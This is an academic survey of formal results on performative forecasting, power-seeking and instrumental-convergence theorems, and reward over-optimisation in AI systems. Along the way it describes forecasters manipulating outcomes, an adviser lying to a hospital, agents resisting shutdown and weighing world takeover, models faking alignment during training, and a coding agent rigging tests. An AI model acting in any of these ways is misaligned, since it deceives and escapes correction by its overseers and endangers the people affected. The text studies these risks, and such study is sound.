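For yes-or-no events, Oesterheld and colleagues show that a specially designed scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small, provided the designer knows a limit on the forecaster's influence. The rule must reward accuracy exponentially more at some probabilities than at others. They compare this to paying a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near two thirds and a few cents near one half. An AI system trained this way might forecast badly where the reward for accuracy is small. They prove that every rule with the same guarantee has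 this defect, and that with three outcomes no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) presents a simple class of scoring rules that removes the incentive to manipulate in a model of yes-or-no prediction with audits. An audit gives the person setting the score information beyond the forecast and the result.

To see how large the errors might be, Oesterheld and colleagues ran simulations with squared error, five possible outcomes and randomly generated linear responses, and obtained results for 948 of 1,000 cases. On average, the best-scoring forecast was 0.10 away from the true probabilities, equivalent to moving about seven percentage points from one outcome to another, and 0.15 away from the fixed point. Inaccuracy was correlated more strongly with the position of the fixed point (0.41) than with the strength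 of the forecaster's influence (0.31). Dishonest forecasts are therefore not rare in this model, but the results are little guide to real forecasters, because nobody knows whether people respond to forecasts in anything like these ways.

The incentive is more worrying when several forecasts could come true. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a newspaper's AI that predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. In their example the chance of a run is

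$$f(p) = p - \tfrac{3}{2}(p-0.1)(p-0.6)(p-0.9)$$

so forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would all be accurate. Under squared error the first and last have the same expected loss, 0.09, even though one usually leaves the bank standing and the other usually doesn't. The best score of all comes from announcing that a run is certain. Customers then withdraw their money 94.6% of the time, and the expected loss is 0.054.

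This matters for the passive, question-answering oracles that some safety proposals rely on. Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein, who co-wrote the scoring-rule paper, worry in an Alignment Forum post that a highly capable oracle could seek predictability on a much larger scale. Human life is fairly chaotic, so the most predictable worlds may be ones in which everyone is dead or under a machine's control. For symmetric scoring rules such as squared error, the incentive towards predictability follows from the mathematics, because an event is easier to score well on when its probability is closer to 0 or 1. But to cause such a catastrophe, an oracle would also need enormous influence, enough skill to find such forecasts, and training that made it pursue the score in this way.

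### Advising someone who acts on the forecast

A forecaster can influence outcomes through a single decision-maker who follows its advice, without influencing a crowd. Suppose a hospital is choosing between treatment A, which works for 60% of patients, and treatment B, which works for 5%. It asks the forecaster for each treatment's probability of success, gives every patient the treatment with the higher forecast, and scores the forecaster by the squared error of its forecast for that treatment.

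If the adviser is honest, the hospital uses A and the expected loss is 0.24. But if the adviser claims that A works for only 4% of patients, the hospital uses B instead. The adviser's forecast for B is perfectly accurate, and the expected loss is less than 0.05. Nobody discovers the lie about A because no patient receives A. The adviser has no interest in harming patients, but its loss is lower when the hospital uses B because B's failure is easy to predict.

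Oesterheld and colleagues trace this problem to Othman and Sandholm, who showed in 2010 that proper scoring rules can reward experts for misleading a decision-maker. One remedy is to align the adviser's score with what the decision-maker wants, for instance by paying the adviser more when patients recover. This gives the adviser a stake in the outcome, so it suits a consultant better than an oracle that is meant to be neutral.

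Chen and colleagues proposed in 2014 that the decision-maker should sometimes choose at random. Random choices alone would not remove the incentive to lie. If the hospital gave one patient in ten the treatment with the lower forecast and counted all patients equally, the honest adviser's expected loss would be about 0.22 and the liar's only about 0.10. The hospital would also have to count each patient who got the treatment with the lower forecast nine times as heavily. Both forecasts would then carry equal weight whichever treatment the hospital preferred, so the adviser would gain nothing by changing the hospital's preference. However, one patient in ten would get the treatment that the hospital believes is worse.

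### When training rewards steering

Ordinary supervised training on historical data never rewards a model for changing what it predicts, because every result in the data was settled before the model existed. Such training therefore doesn't contain the incentive illustrated by the best-scoring forecasts above.

Training on historical data leaves open what the model will do once people read its forecasts. Hudson and Treutlein point out that the historical data contain no case in which the model's forecast affected the result. A model that accounts for the effects of its forecast can therefore fit the data as well as one that predicts what would happen if nobody saw the forecast. They consider a forecaster that ignores all its effects to be the safest kind, but think it unlikely to arise by default. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that a model trained only on historical data may well not learn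 to take its effects into account. These are informed guesses about how models generalise, and there is no theorem that shows which is right.

The objection weakens further when results from deployment enter the training data, although retraining alone is less dangerous than it may appear. Each round of retraining treats the latest outcomes as fixed and finds the forecast that fits them best. Suppose the website announces 70%, and as a result 62% of concerts sell out. Retraining holds the 62% fixed and lowers the forecast towards it. A method that follows the score after deployment also counts the change in ticket sales, and it raises the forecast because the loss keeps falling as the forecast rises from 70% to 100%. Oesterheld and colleagues show that retraining methods lead to fixed points under suitable conditions, whereas following the gradient of the deployed score leads to the steering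 forecasts.

Retraining can still have serious effects even when it doesn't reward steering. In the bank example, a forecaster that starts at 55% will drift down to 10% with repeated retraining, while one that starts at 65% will drift up to 90%. Whether a bank run becomes likely depends on where the forecaster happened to start, even though nothing in the training favours a run.

Some methods are designed to optimise a predictor's score after deployment. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) lists several that target the performative optimum, including bandit methods, which try different options and learn from the results. A developer could reasonably choose one of these methods because the performative optimum has the lowest loss in use. Such a method rewards steering whenever steering lowers the loss, whether or not the developer has considered this.

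A model can also learn how forecasts affect events by ordinary supervised learning, if its training data record earlier forecasts alongside the outcomes. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, show that this is impossible in general when each earlier forecast was fully determined by a person's features, because the effect of the forecast then can't be separated from the effect of the features. It becomes possible under certain conditions, for instance if the forecasts contained some randomness or took only a few distinct values. They recommend recording forecasts so that developers can foresee a new model's effects before deploying it. Knowing how forecasts affect events would help a system find forecasts that steer those events, though it provides no reason to use them.

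Choosing between finished models can provide that reason even if the developer trained them all on old data, as it could for the traffic forecasters compared across fifty cities. Suppose the website's owner has three versions, which announce 50%, 70% and 100%. If the owner tests them on records from a period when the site announced 50%, their expected losses are 0.25, 0.29 and 0.50, so the owner keeps the honest version, which announces 50%. In live tests on separate but similar sets of concerts, the expected losses are 0.25, 0.242 and 0.20, so the owner will tend to keep the version that always announces 100%.

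This happens more reliably as the owner collects more data. The version that announces 100% has about a 78% chance of beating the honest one after 25 concerts, and a chance above 99% after 400.

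## Formal arguments that most goals favour gaining power

The concert website gains from influencing ticket sales because of how its owner scores forecasts. The instrumental convergence thesis, that things like survival and resources help with many different final goals, is much more general. If it is right, people can predict something about an agent's behaviour without knowing its final goal.

The best-known statements of the thesis come from Steve Omohundro (2008) and Nick Bostrom (2012). *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) sets out the goals that they and others have proposed. An agent can't pursue anything if it no longer exists, so almost any goal gives an agent a reason to survive. It also has a reason to keep its goals as they are. In the stock example, an AI system's goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. If someone changed its goal to making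 as few as possible, there would probably be fewer paperclips, which is a much worse outcome by the system's current goal. Money, energy and computing power help with most projects. Information and better reasoning help an agent pick actions that work, and keeping its options open lets it adapt when circumstances change. Many of these goals are forms of power, meaning the ability to influence outcomes.

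Bostrom added the orthogonality thesis, roughly that intelligence doesn't guarantee any particular final goals. A very capable system might therefore seek power for a purpose that doesn't include people. The computer scientist Marvin Minsky imagined a machine that turns the whole planet into computers to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical conjecture. Others dismiss such stories as anthropomorphism, because machines, unlike people, didn't evolve to compete for power. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to clarify this dispute with a theorem.

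### Counting the goals that favour survival

Turner and colleagues use Markov decision processes, the standard model of reinforcement learning. These are like the environments that Richens and colleagues studied, but with a reward attached to each state and a discount rate *γ* between 0 and 1. A reward one step later counts *γ* times as much, so when *γ* is near 0 almost nothing beyond the next moment counts, and later rewards count for more as *γ* approaches 1. An optimal policy earns the highest possible total discounted reward.

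Suppose a robot is in a corridor. It can switch itself off for good, or step into a hall and from there enter a kitchen, a library or a workshop, each of which locks behind it. It cannot stay in the corridor or the hall, so it will spend nearly all of its future in one of four end states, three of which are rooms.

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. To measure the power of a state *s*, they draw reward functions *R* from some distribution and average how well an optimal agent could do from there:

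$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big]$$

Here *V*\* is the highest total discounted reward the agent can get from *s*. The formula subtracts the reward for *s* because the agent cannot change where it already is, and the fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as *γ* approaches 1. If every reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, the power of being off is 1/2, the average of a single draw, and the power of the hall is 3/4, the average of the best of three draws. One action seeks more power than another if it leads, on average, to states with more power, so stepping into the hall seeks more power than switching off.

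These figures depend on the distribution of rewards. A distribution that always favours being off would give the off state the most power. Turner and colleagues avoid choosing a distribution by comparing each distribution, or each single reward function, with its own rearrangements. Suppose the four end states have rewards of 10, 6, 3 and 1 in some order. Six of the 24 possible assignments give the 10 to the off state, so a patient robot should switch itself off under a quarter of the assignments and enter a room under the rest. Any four different numbers give the same fractions.

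| Number of rooms | Assignments under which switching off is best | Power of the hall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 3 | 25% | 0.75 |
| 9 | 10% | 0.90 |
| 99 | 1% | 0.99 |

The proof works by swapping rewards. If an assignment makes switching off best, swapping the reward for being off with the reward for the kitchen gives the kitchen the highest reward, so the robot should go there. Two different assignments remain different after the swap, so going to one of the rooms is best under at least as many assignments as switching off is.

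In the theorem, "most reward functions" means that, for every reward function, at least as many of its rearrangements favour the larger set of options as favour the smaller one. The theorem counts each rearrangement equally, however likely a developer would be to choose it. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this and note that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but they suspect that it may be hard to find one that doesn't reward harmful power-seeking.

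The result also depends on how patient the agent is, meaning how much it values future rewards. A robot with *γ* equal to 0 compares only the off state with the hall, and under random rewards each is equally likely to be better. Survival is favoured only when the robot counts what it could do later. Even for patient agents, the theorem mostly describes where they end up, and Turner and colleagues give an example in which gaining power is a detour for most reward functions.

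They conjecture that patient optimal agents would also accumulate resources at the expense of others, but don't prove it. An earlier model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares (2015) deals with resources. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) describes the model as dividing the universe into regions and giving a superintelligent agent preferences about the state of each one. The agent will take the resources from any region it doesn't care about whenever it can use them better elsewhere. This is unsurprising once indifference is assumed, and it leaves open the question people care about, which is whether a real system would be indifferent to the region they live in.

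### Agents that are trained rather than optimal

Real agents are rarely optimal, but Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, show that the argument doesn't require optimality. It relies instead on retargetability, which means that changing a decision procedure's settings can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. In the robot's case, the settings are the four rewards. If an assignment of rewards makes the robot switch off, swapping the off state's reward with that of any of the three rooms produces an assignment that sends the robot to a room. No two of these swaps produce the same assignment, so at least three times as many assignments send the robot to a room as make it switch off. In general, if there are *n* such swaps, the ratio is at least *n* to one.

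Many procedures besides maximising reward meet this condition, including picking an end state at random. A procedure that always switches off fails it, because changing its settings does not change what it does.

Turner and Tadepalli apply the idea to Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player collects treasure in a temple full of traps. Suppose the designers reward an agent for the items it holds at the end, and a key in the first room is worth more than a sword elsewhere. The agent learns to stay in the first room with the key. If the designers swap these values, an agent that explores well will leave to fetch the sword. DQN, a reinforcement learning algorithm from 2015, explores too poorly to leave the first room under any such reward, so designers can't retarget it in this way. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better algorithms will generally be easier to retarget, since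 developers want methods that work for many tasks, and that the resulting agents will tend more strongly to gain power.

However, the conclusion depends on which rewards we rearrange. Suppose a player has five possible moves and dies unless it picks one particular move. Rearranging the rewards for outcomes favours staying alive, because a living player can reach many different outcomes, but rearranging the rewards for moves favours a fatal move in four cases out of five. Turner and Tadepalli consider retargeting over moves less concerning and less useful in practice. That seems right, because people mostly give agents tasks by describing the result they want. But the theorem then gives reason to worry about agents that pursue results, and much less about agents that have learned to prefer certain kinds of action.

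In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramár (2023) consider an agent that faces a choice about shutdown in a situation it didn't encounter in training. Under their assumptions, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state the agent can visit repeatedly doesn't change any reward it received in training, so the training record is compatible with both reward functions.

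In their model the agent visits the shutdown state only once, so it collects that reward only once. Suppose *γ* is 0.95, which makes an endlessly repeated reward worth 20 times a single one. An agent with a reward of 10 for shutdown and 0.3 for the repeatable state should shut down, because carrying on is worth only 6. Exchanging the two rewards makes shutdown worth 0.3 and carrying on worth 200, so the agent should then carry on. The exchange often fails to reverse a choice to carry on. With a reward of 10 for shutdown and 1 for the repeatable state, the agent should carry on both before the exchange, when carrying on is worth 20, and after it, when carrying on is worth 200 and shutdown is worth 1.

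### Power in decision trees

These results assume that an agent maximises rewards that add up over time. Tarsney drops this assumption and uses decision trees, in which choices and chance events lead to final outcomes. The agent assigns a utility to each outcome and maximises expected utility. At any point in the tree, each strategy it could follow produces a lottery, meaning a probability distribution over outcomes. Roughly, an agent has more power when it has a wider set of lotteries to choose from.

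Tarsney draws the agent's utility function at random to represent ignorance about its goals. He requires that swapping the utilities of two outcomes doesn't make a function any more or less likely, that every range of utilities is possible, and that the agent is almost certain to care about some outcomes more than others. He then offers the agent a choice between two positions and proves which it will choose under four definitions of "more power".

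| The more powerful position offers | How likely the random agent is to choose it |
|---|---|
| all the lotteries of the other position, and some others | more likely than not |
| lotteries that extend beyond the other position's in every direction | almost certain |
| all the lotteries of the other position after some relabelling of outcomes, and some others | at least as likely as not |
| lotteries that, after some relabelling, extend beyond the other position's in every direction | more likely than not |

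Survival usually keeps all the old lotteries available and adds others. An agent that survives can do nothing, which leaves the world roughly as it would be without the agent, or it can act. The same is true of free information, which an agent can always ignore. But "more likely than not" may mean a probability only slightly above one half. When one position offers every lottery that another does and some more, an agent whose favourite lottery is available in both chooses between them with equal probability. The proof guarantees only that some possible goals favour the position with more lotteries, and those goals could be very rare.

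Most real choices give up some possibilities to gain others, and the definitions often fail to rank such options. Suppose a travel agency sends a customer to one of four cities by lottery and lets her influence the draw. Under a veto plan, she can remove one city, which gives each of the others a chance of one third. Under a boost plan, she can raise one city's chance to one half, which leaves each of the others with one sixth.

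| Customer | Expected utility with the veto | Expected utility with the boost |
|---|---|---|
| Loves three cities and hates one | 1 | 5/6 |
| Loves one city and hates three | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An easily pleased customer prefers the veto and a hard-to-please one prefers the boost, so nobody can predict a customer's choice without knowing something about her tastes. Tarsney uses such choices to prove that no way of ranking all positions by power can always predict which position a random agent is more likely to choose.

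Absolute power is a special case because if the customer can name her city, no other position is better for her, whatever her tastes. Nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive, because expected utility changes smoothly with the available lotteries. Tarsney concludes that the thesis predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining almost complete control. It may predict little in a world of many powerful agents, where pursuing power is risky and rules out other desirable things such as a quiet private life.

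One agent can also gain power without another losing it. Tarsney imagines friends ordering pizza who are all so deferential that they would accept anyone's suggestion, so each has absolute power over the toppings. Agents have reason to fight over power when they want different things and won't give way, but his theorems don't cover this case.

### Whether a useful goal becomes a dangerous one

The philosopher Dmitri Gallow accepts that some goals are convergent, but he doesn't think power is one of them. According to Thorstad, Gallow's results suggest that if we assume little about an agent's designers, the only convergent goals are preserving options, preserving current aims and leaving less of the future to chance. Disempowering people might even reduce an agent's options, because it would have fewer others to interact with.

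Gallow also complains, in a passage that Tarsney quotes, that some definitions make the value of power tautological. For example, power is useful by definition if it means being able to pursue your ends without giving anything up. Tarsney replies that his own elementary results still have consequences, such as that an agent would accept some risk of a bad outcome to gain lotteries in every direction. Their views may be closer than they appear, since Tarsney uses "power" to mean roughly a wider set of options. They leave open how often an agent could gain those options only by taking them from people.

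*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) separates three claims that discussions of instrumental convergence often conflate. Goal realisation is the claim that certain things would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals. Goal pursuit is the claim that many intelligent agents would probably pursue those things. Catastrophic goal pursuit is the claim that they would pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad admits that money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. He argues that the case for an existential catastrophe depends on catastrophic goal pursuit, the strongest claim, but that its defenders mostly support the weaker two.

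Thorstad calls one version of this problem premise shifting. The theorem of Turner and colleagues concerns keeping options open and avoiding shutdown. He thinks shutdown avoidance matters mainly at a later stage of the argument, as a reason to think that people couldn't stop a system that was already trying to disempower them. This reading seems a little too narrow, because the theorem also covers harmless goals. A robot that just prefers the library could have a reason to stop someone from switching it off. Still, having a reason to avoid shutdown is very different from taking control of humanity, and Turner and colleagues connect the two with a conjecture.

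### Dreamland and rearranged values

Another of Thorstad's objections concerns the counting itself. He imagines replacing the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless internal states that an agent can move around in but never leave. Suppose an engineer gives the corridor robot a permanent sleep mode with nine states, each with a different flock of sheep to count. With nine sleeping states and three rooms, the best end state is a sleeping state for three quarters of the reward assignments, so the theorem's method favours going to sleep. If there were 99 rooms, the engineer would need 297 sleeping states to get the same fraction.

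According to Thorstad, this leaves defenders with two unattractive replies. They can accept the result, but then developers can make agents harmless by telling them about Dreamland. Or they can say that a sophisticated agent would see that all the flocks are much the same, but then they can no longer infer much from shutdown being a single state.

The flocks are surely much the same. None of them makes any difference outside the robot, so we could count them as one outcome, and with three rooms the fraction that favours sleep would fall back to a quarter. But we would then have to treat the rooms in the same way. If the robot's only goal is to deliver parcels, and it can't deliver any from any of the rooms, the rooms also count as one outcome and the robot has no reason to prefer them to sleep. We have to know which differences matter to the agent before we can count outcomes, and the theorem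 doesn't specify them.

Tarsney's result about inclusion avoids this difficulty, because its proof doesn't rely on counting or rearranging outcomes. If a robot that stays on can still go to sleep tomorrow, staying on keeps every option it has tonight and adds others, however many flocks there are. This holds only if the robot loses nothing by waiting, which isn't true of a robot with a strong enough preference for going to sleep tonight.

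Thorstad also objects that we can learn little about an agent's actual values by rearranging them. Suppose he values helping an old lady across the street at 1, robbing her at −100, blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. Helping her is best under only a quarter of the rearrangements of these numbers, just as switching off was best for the robot with three rooms. Yet it would be absurd to conclude that he had a 75% chance of becoming a criminal. His values came from his upbringing and his capacity to learn, which made some rearrangements far less likely than others. Adding more ways of harming the lady would lower the fraction but hardly affect how likely he was to harm her.

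This is a good objection to treating the fraction as a probability, but it is less reassuring about AI systems, because it assumes that training will shape their values about as reliably as upbringing shapes most people's. In support, Thorstad points to the moral understanding of language models. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would consider infecting everyone with tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. But an answer about an imagined case is weak evidence of what a system would do as an agent, which experiments on language-model agents test more directly.

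Tarsney points out that power-seeking doesn't have to be highly probable for the risk to be serious. A 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be more than enough to worry about. He also suggests that if we know nothing about an agent's basic preferences, it is as likely to dislike seeking power for its own sake as to like it. But developers do know something about those preferences, because they choose the training.

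### When power is worth the cost

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has argued at length that power-seeking AI could cause a catastrophe, and Thorstad criticises his version of the argument. But in a passage that Tarsney quotes, Carlsmith claims only that an agent pursuing problematic objectives will generally have incentives to gain power "other things equal". He has since explained more fully when other things are equal enough, using an attempt to take over the world as his main example.

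On this account, the agent must be able to make plans, act on them and stick to them, and it must consider a plan that involves taking control. It must also care about some result in the world over a long enough period. Taking over the world doesn't help an assistant fetch coffee within five minutes if the takeover would take longer than that.

Even an agent that meets all these conditions has to compare the attempt with its best peaceful alternative, which might include earning money and trading. Let *B* be the value of that alternative to the agent, *q* the chance that the attempt succeeds, *S* the value of success, *c* the agent's dislike of what it would have to do on the way, and *F* the value of failure. The attempt is worthwhile only if

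$$q\,(S-c) + (1-q)\,F > B$$

Suppose success is worth 1 and failure is worth 0.

| Value of the peaceful alternative | Chance of success needed if the agent doesn't mind the means | Chance needed if its dislike of the means costs 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | above 50% | above 62.5% |
| 0.7 | above 70% | above 87.5% |
| 0.9 | above 90% | never worthwhile |

If the agent fears failure, the threshold rises again. With a peaceful alternative worth 0.5, no dislike of the means and a failure worth −1, it would need a chance of success above 75%. All these agents would prefer to have control if someone handed it to them, so goal realisation holds for all of them, but many would not try to seize it.

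Carlsmith argues that the classic case for AI risk avoids these calculations by assuming that an AI system could take over very easily and in many ways. When success is practically certain, the agent can ignore the consequences of failure and may attempt a takeover for a small benefit. If it dislikes one method, such as lying, it can probably find another. Without that assumption, much depends on the details of the agent's motives, and even imprecise training against deception or violence might be enough to make it decide against a takeover. Carlsmith and Tarsney therefore reach a similar conclusion by different arguments, namely that convergence predicts the behaviour of an overwhelmingly powerful agent better than that of a moderately powerful one.

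### What training would have to do

The theorems show that, under a wide range of goals, an agent that pursues outcomes patiently enough often does better by staying in operation and keeping its options open. The chance that a developer produces an agent with one of those goals depends on how strongly training favours some goals over others.

Suppose a robot can end up in any of 99 rooms or switched off, and training is equally likely to make it prefer any one of these 100 end states. It then has a 1% chance of preferring to be switched off. If training makes that preference 1,000 times as likely as a preference for any particular room, the chance rises to about 91%. With 10,000 rooms it would fall to about 9%, provided each new room had its own small chance of becoming the robot's favourite. But if the robot has learned a general rule, such as switching off whenever its operator asks, new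 rooms may make no difference. Thorstad's analogy with human values assumes something like a general rule. The counting arguments leave such a rule out because they treat the rewards for different states as freely exchangeable.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) gives a reason to doubt that training would reliably instil the right rule. It argues that a system with misaligned goals would behave well during training for as long as it predicted that its supervisors would penalise bad behaviour. The system would therefore earn high rewards, which would reinforce its misaligned goals. After training, once it noticed that its circumstances had changed, it would seek power more openly. Training could thus fail to remove a dangerous goal, but the argument relies on a separate claim that highly capable systems will probably develop broad misaligned goals in the first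 place.

The goal an agent acquires can also differ from the reward developers specify, as with the CoinRun agent that learned to run to the end of the level instead of seeking the coin. Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge this gap, and only speculate that different rewards would instil different internal goals. An agent rewarded for accepting shutdown might learn to accept it in general, or only when an operator is watching. Agents following either rule could earn the same reward throughout training, so developers could tell them apart only by examining the agents themselves or by testing them in situations where the two rules lead to different actions.

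## Formal results on optimising an imperfect objective

An agent that pursues exactly the objective its developers specified can still do harm if that objective is only a proxy for what they want. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, for example, developers rewarded an agent for hitting checkpoints, and it learned to circle endlessly collecting them instead of finishing the race. Maier, Maier and David (2025) use this case in *Take Goodhart Seriously* to illustrate Goodhart's law, an idea from economics usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

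The slogan leaves out when a measure fails and how badly, which depends on how strong and how broad the optimisation is. Weak selection may never reach the cases in which the proxy and the real goal diverge. When optimisation is broad, so that a system can affect many things but is scored on only a few, it can sacrifice the rest.

### Choosing harder with a flawed score

Suppose a language model writes several answers to a question, and a program scores them and picks the highest. The score is the answer's true quality, plus 10 points if the answer contains an invented but impressive citation, which one answer in 1,000 does. True quality follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

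| Answers to choose from | Average true quality of the chosen answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 1.4 |
| 3,000 | 0.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.2 |

Among 100 answers, probably none contains an invented citation, so the program picks a good answer. Among 3,000, a few usually do, and the program picks one of those even if it is otherwise mediocre. Among a million, about 1,000 do, and the program picks the best of them. If the bonus instead varied enormously from one citation to the next, the program would mostly choose the answer with the biggest bonus, and the average quality of its picks would fall back towards 0 and stay there.

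Maier and colleagues state the general condition in terms of tails, meaning how common extreme values are. If extremely good results are more common than extremely large errors in the proxy, optimisation stays useful (the benign case). As large errors become relatively more common, the proxy first loses its connection with the goal (weak Goodhart), and then further optimisation makes the real results worse (strong Goodhart), in some models without bound. The proofs cover only particular families of distributions, and they describe the limit of extreme optimisation. The example above counts as benign because the bonus never exceeds 10 and true quality has no maximum, but that does not help someone choosing among 3,000 answers.

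Optimising an imperfect proxy doesn't always affect true quality in the same way. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that adding a constant to every score does no harm, because the ranking stays the same. It also cites work by Khalaf and colleagues in which true quality, depending on the conditions, can improve throughout, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover.

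### Measured over-optimisation

Developers often optimise a language model against a reward model, a second model trained to predict which of two answers people will prefer. In an early study, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens as this optimisation gets stronger. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people and trained proxy reward models on its judgements. As they optimised harder against a proxy, the gold score first rose and then fell.

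The usual measure of strength in these experiments is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is how far the model's answers have moved, statistically, from those of the original model. Picking the best of 10 answers gives a divergence of about 1.4, and picking the best of 8,192 gives about 8. If *d* is the square root of the divergence, one formula for the gain in true score is

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

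where *α* and *β* depend on the reward model and its data. This curve falls back to zero at about 2.7 times the distance at which it peaks. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that the formula also fits methods that train on preferences directly, without a separate reward model. They used GPT-4's verdicts as the true score. A simple quadratic in *d* fitted about as well, so the evidence for a rise and fall is better than the evidence for this particular formula.

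Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. They find that the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\, K\}}$$

where *M* is the number of comparisons between answers and *K* is the permitted divergence. Up to about *K* = log *M*, stronger optimisation can still help. Beyond that, the data are the bottleneck and stronger optimisation risks exploiting the proxy's errors. The returns to data are very poor. In their theoretical model, if every comparison is relevant to every question, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling on the gain by only 37%.

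They tested the law with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold score at any strength of selection, using 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each. With the smallest proxy and noiseless labels, the square root of log *M* explained 99.2% of the variation in this highest score, but plain log *M* explained 99.0%, so the test hardly separates the two. It rules out growth in proportion to *M*, which explained only 57%. However, a gold model may also score some answers wrongly, and an experiment that treats its scores as the truth cannot detect this.

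The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback during optimisation slows over-optimisation, but that the gains shrink with each round.

### Features that the proxy leaves out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study a model in which an AI system's objective includes only some of the features of the world that people care about. Limited resources force trade-offs among these features.

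Their example is a recommender system with four features: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The designers score the system on revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being start at 7 each. Suppose also that the two features in each pair always stay equal and that no feature can fall below 0.

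| Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy score | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The system does some good at first, because revenue and engagement are low and easy to increase. Once all four features reach 5, the loss of diversity and well-being outweighs each further gain in revenue or engagement, but the proxy score keeps rising.

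Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if such a system settles into a steady state, every omitted feature ends at its lowest possible value. If one were higher, the system could reduce it further to improve a feature that the objective includes. They note that this isn't necessarily bad, and in the example the loss is only about 2 points compared with the start.

Their main theorem assumes that pushing the world far enough in any direction is either impossible or undesirable. Under that assumption, optimising an incomplete proxy will eventually push utility below any given level, provided an omitted feature can get bad enough. This holds for any incomplete proxy that rewards increases in the features it counts, and for any algorithm that fully optimises that proxy.

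The assumption fails if features always trade off at the same rate. If a system can always exchange one point of well-being for one point of revenue, and the two are always worth the same, it can exchange any amount without changing the total. Most things people value aren't like this. For example, the last hour of sleep in a night is worth less than the first. It is less clear that omitted features can fall without limit. In practice, the size of the loss depends on how bad they can get, which the theorem does not specify.

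Designers could stop the system from changing the omitted features, so that every gain on the proxy is a real gain. But they would have to protect many features, and may not be able to list them all. They could instead keep revising the objective. For example, the recommender's owner could reward revenue and engagement while they are scarce, then stop or change the objective when all four features reach 5. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that such revisions can guarantee improvement if the system wastes no resources and changes the world slowly compared with how fast people react. The system must also let people revise its objective, and the power-seeking theorems give some reason to doubt that it would.

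### Two baselines and a definition of catastrophe

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much a designer would have to tell a very capable agent to make it safe. They call an objective consequentialist if it scores only outcomes. A deontological objective scores the actions themselves, as when developers train a system to imitate people. Consequentialist objectives are attractive because a developer can reward a system for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it.

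Marklund and colleagues model a designer whose true reward for each outcome is between −1 and 1. The agent knows its environment and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. They compare the agent's results with two baselines.

The contemporary value is the best average result from a policy chosen with no information about the environment or what the designer wants. A robot controlled by a randomly initialised network, for example, will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. The primordial value is the best average result from a fully capable agent that optimises a reward function containing no such information. A superintelligent robot that maximised a random function of its camera images might make the world unrecognisable, so Marklund and colleagues expect this value to be close to zero and far below the contemporary one.

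They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold somewhere between these baselines. A threshold just under the contemporary value would count some fairly mild disappointments as catastrophic, but they have worse outcomes in mind. Suppose a utility company scores a coding agent on the number of power cuts and on whether its software passes simulated tests. Most power cuts are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. A capable agent could loosen the limits and then alter the simulator so that the tests still pass, creating a serious risk of a much larger blackout. An agent acting at random would struggle to get any change to the software accepted.

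### How much information a safe proxy needs

Let *I* be the information, in bits, that the proxy contains about the true reward. If the agent's average result reaches the safety threshold *V*†, Marklund and colleagues prove that

$$I \ge \frac{1}{p}\left[V^\dagger \log_2\frac{V^\dagger}{b} + (1-V^\dagger)\log_2\frac{1-V^\dagger}{1-b}\right]$$

Here *b* is the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the reward behind it. *p* is attainability, the chance that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, averaged over the environments it might face. The formula uses the value of *p* for the most attainable outcome.

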